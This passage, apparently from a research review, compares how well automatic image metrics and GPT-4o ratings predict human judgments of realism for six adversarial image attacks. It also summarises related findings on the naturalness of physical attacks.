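Surveys cost money, so a formula that predicted people's ratings would be very useful. Fazlija and colleagues compared the ratings from their survey with several possible substitutes. For each of eight automatic measures, they ranked the six attacks and awarded points, from five for the best to none for the worst, so an attack could score at most 40. They also asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to rate the pictures on the scale people had used.

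| Attack | Human rating | Points from automatic measures | Correlation of TOPIQ with human ratings | Caught by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 17 | 0.10 | 29.5% |
| SemanticAdv | −1.06 | 21 | 0.46 | 89.1% |
| ACA | −1.16 | 11 | 0.14 | 61.4% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 21 | 0.27 | 88.7% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 19 | −0.06 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | 31 | 0.13 | 94.7% |

Natural Color Fool scored best on the automatic measures by a wide margin, although people rated it lowest. The number of pictures may partly explain this. Most of the eight measures compare whole sets of pictures, and Fréchet distance, the calculation behind FID, tends to be larger for small sets. Natural Color Fool succeeded on about 2,700 photographs and had the lowest distance, 147, while AdvPP succeeded on 241 and had the highest, 1,865. A high success rate may therefore have improved an attack's score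 for realism.

Measures that compare each picture with its own original avoid that problem, but they did poorly too. Fazlija and colleagues tried 15 of them, including SSIM and LPIPS. The most consistent was TOPIQ, a trained quality model, and its correlation with human ratings exceeded 0.3 for only one attack. Some of the disagreement must be noise in the ratings, since each Natural Color Fool picture had fewer than two on average. But noise can't explain all of it, because AdvPP's pictures had about ten ratings each and the correlation was still only 0.10.

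Laidlaw and colleagues found a much higher correlation for LPIPS, but it came from averages over whole attacks, so it doesn't contradict these results. Predicting which of two pictures from the same attack looks more real is much harder.

GPT-4o did better as a rough filter. It gave positive ratings to 95.8% of the real photographs and negative ratings to at least 88% of the pictures from four attacks. But it rated fewer than a third of AdvPP's pictures negatively, and its average rating for them was +0.50, while people's average was −0.52. If an attack succeeded on all 2,966 photographs, rating the results with GPT-4o would cost about $4.90, compared with roughly $293 for a survey. GPT-4o is therefore worth using to reject an attack early, but a good score from it can't replace a survey.

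For physical attacks, Li and colleagues found a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.46 for SSIM and only 0.11 for LPIPS. On 504 photographs of real scenes, the correlations fell to 0.36 for SSIM and −0.27 for LPIPS, so the pictures LPIPS scored as better tended to look slightly less natural to people. Li and colleagues advise against using either metric to judge naturalness in physical attacks.

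Training on human ratings of adversarial images helped far more than the choice of formula. On the simulated cars, an ordinary ResNet-50 reached a correlation of 0.11 when trained on a standard collection of image-quality ratings, and 0.69 when Li and colleagues trained it on their own ratings. Their custom network, which also learned from the eye-tracking data, reached 0.75 on the simulated cars but only 0.43 on the real photographs.
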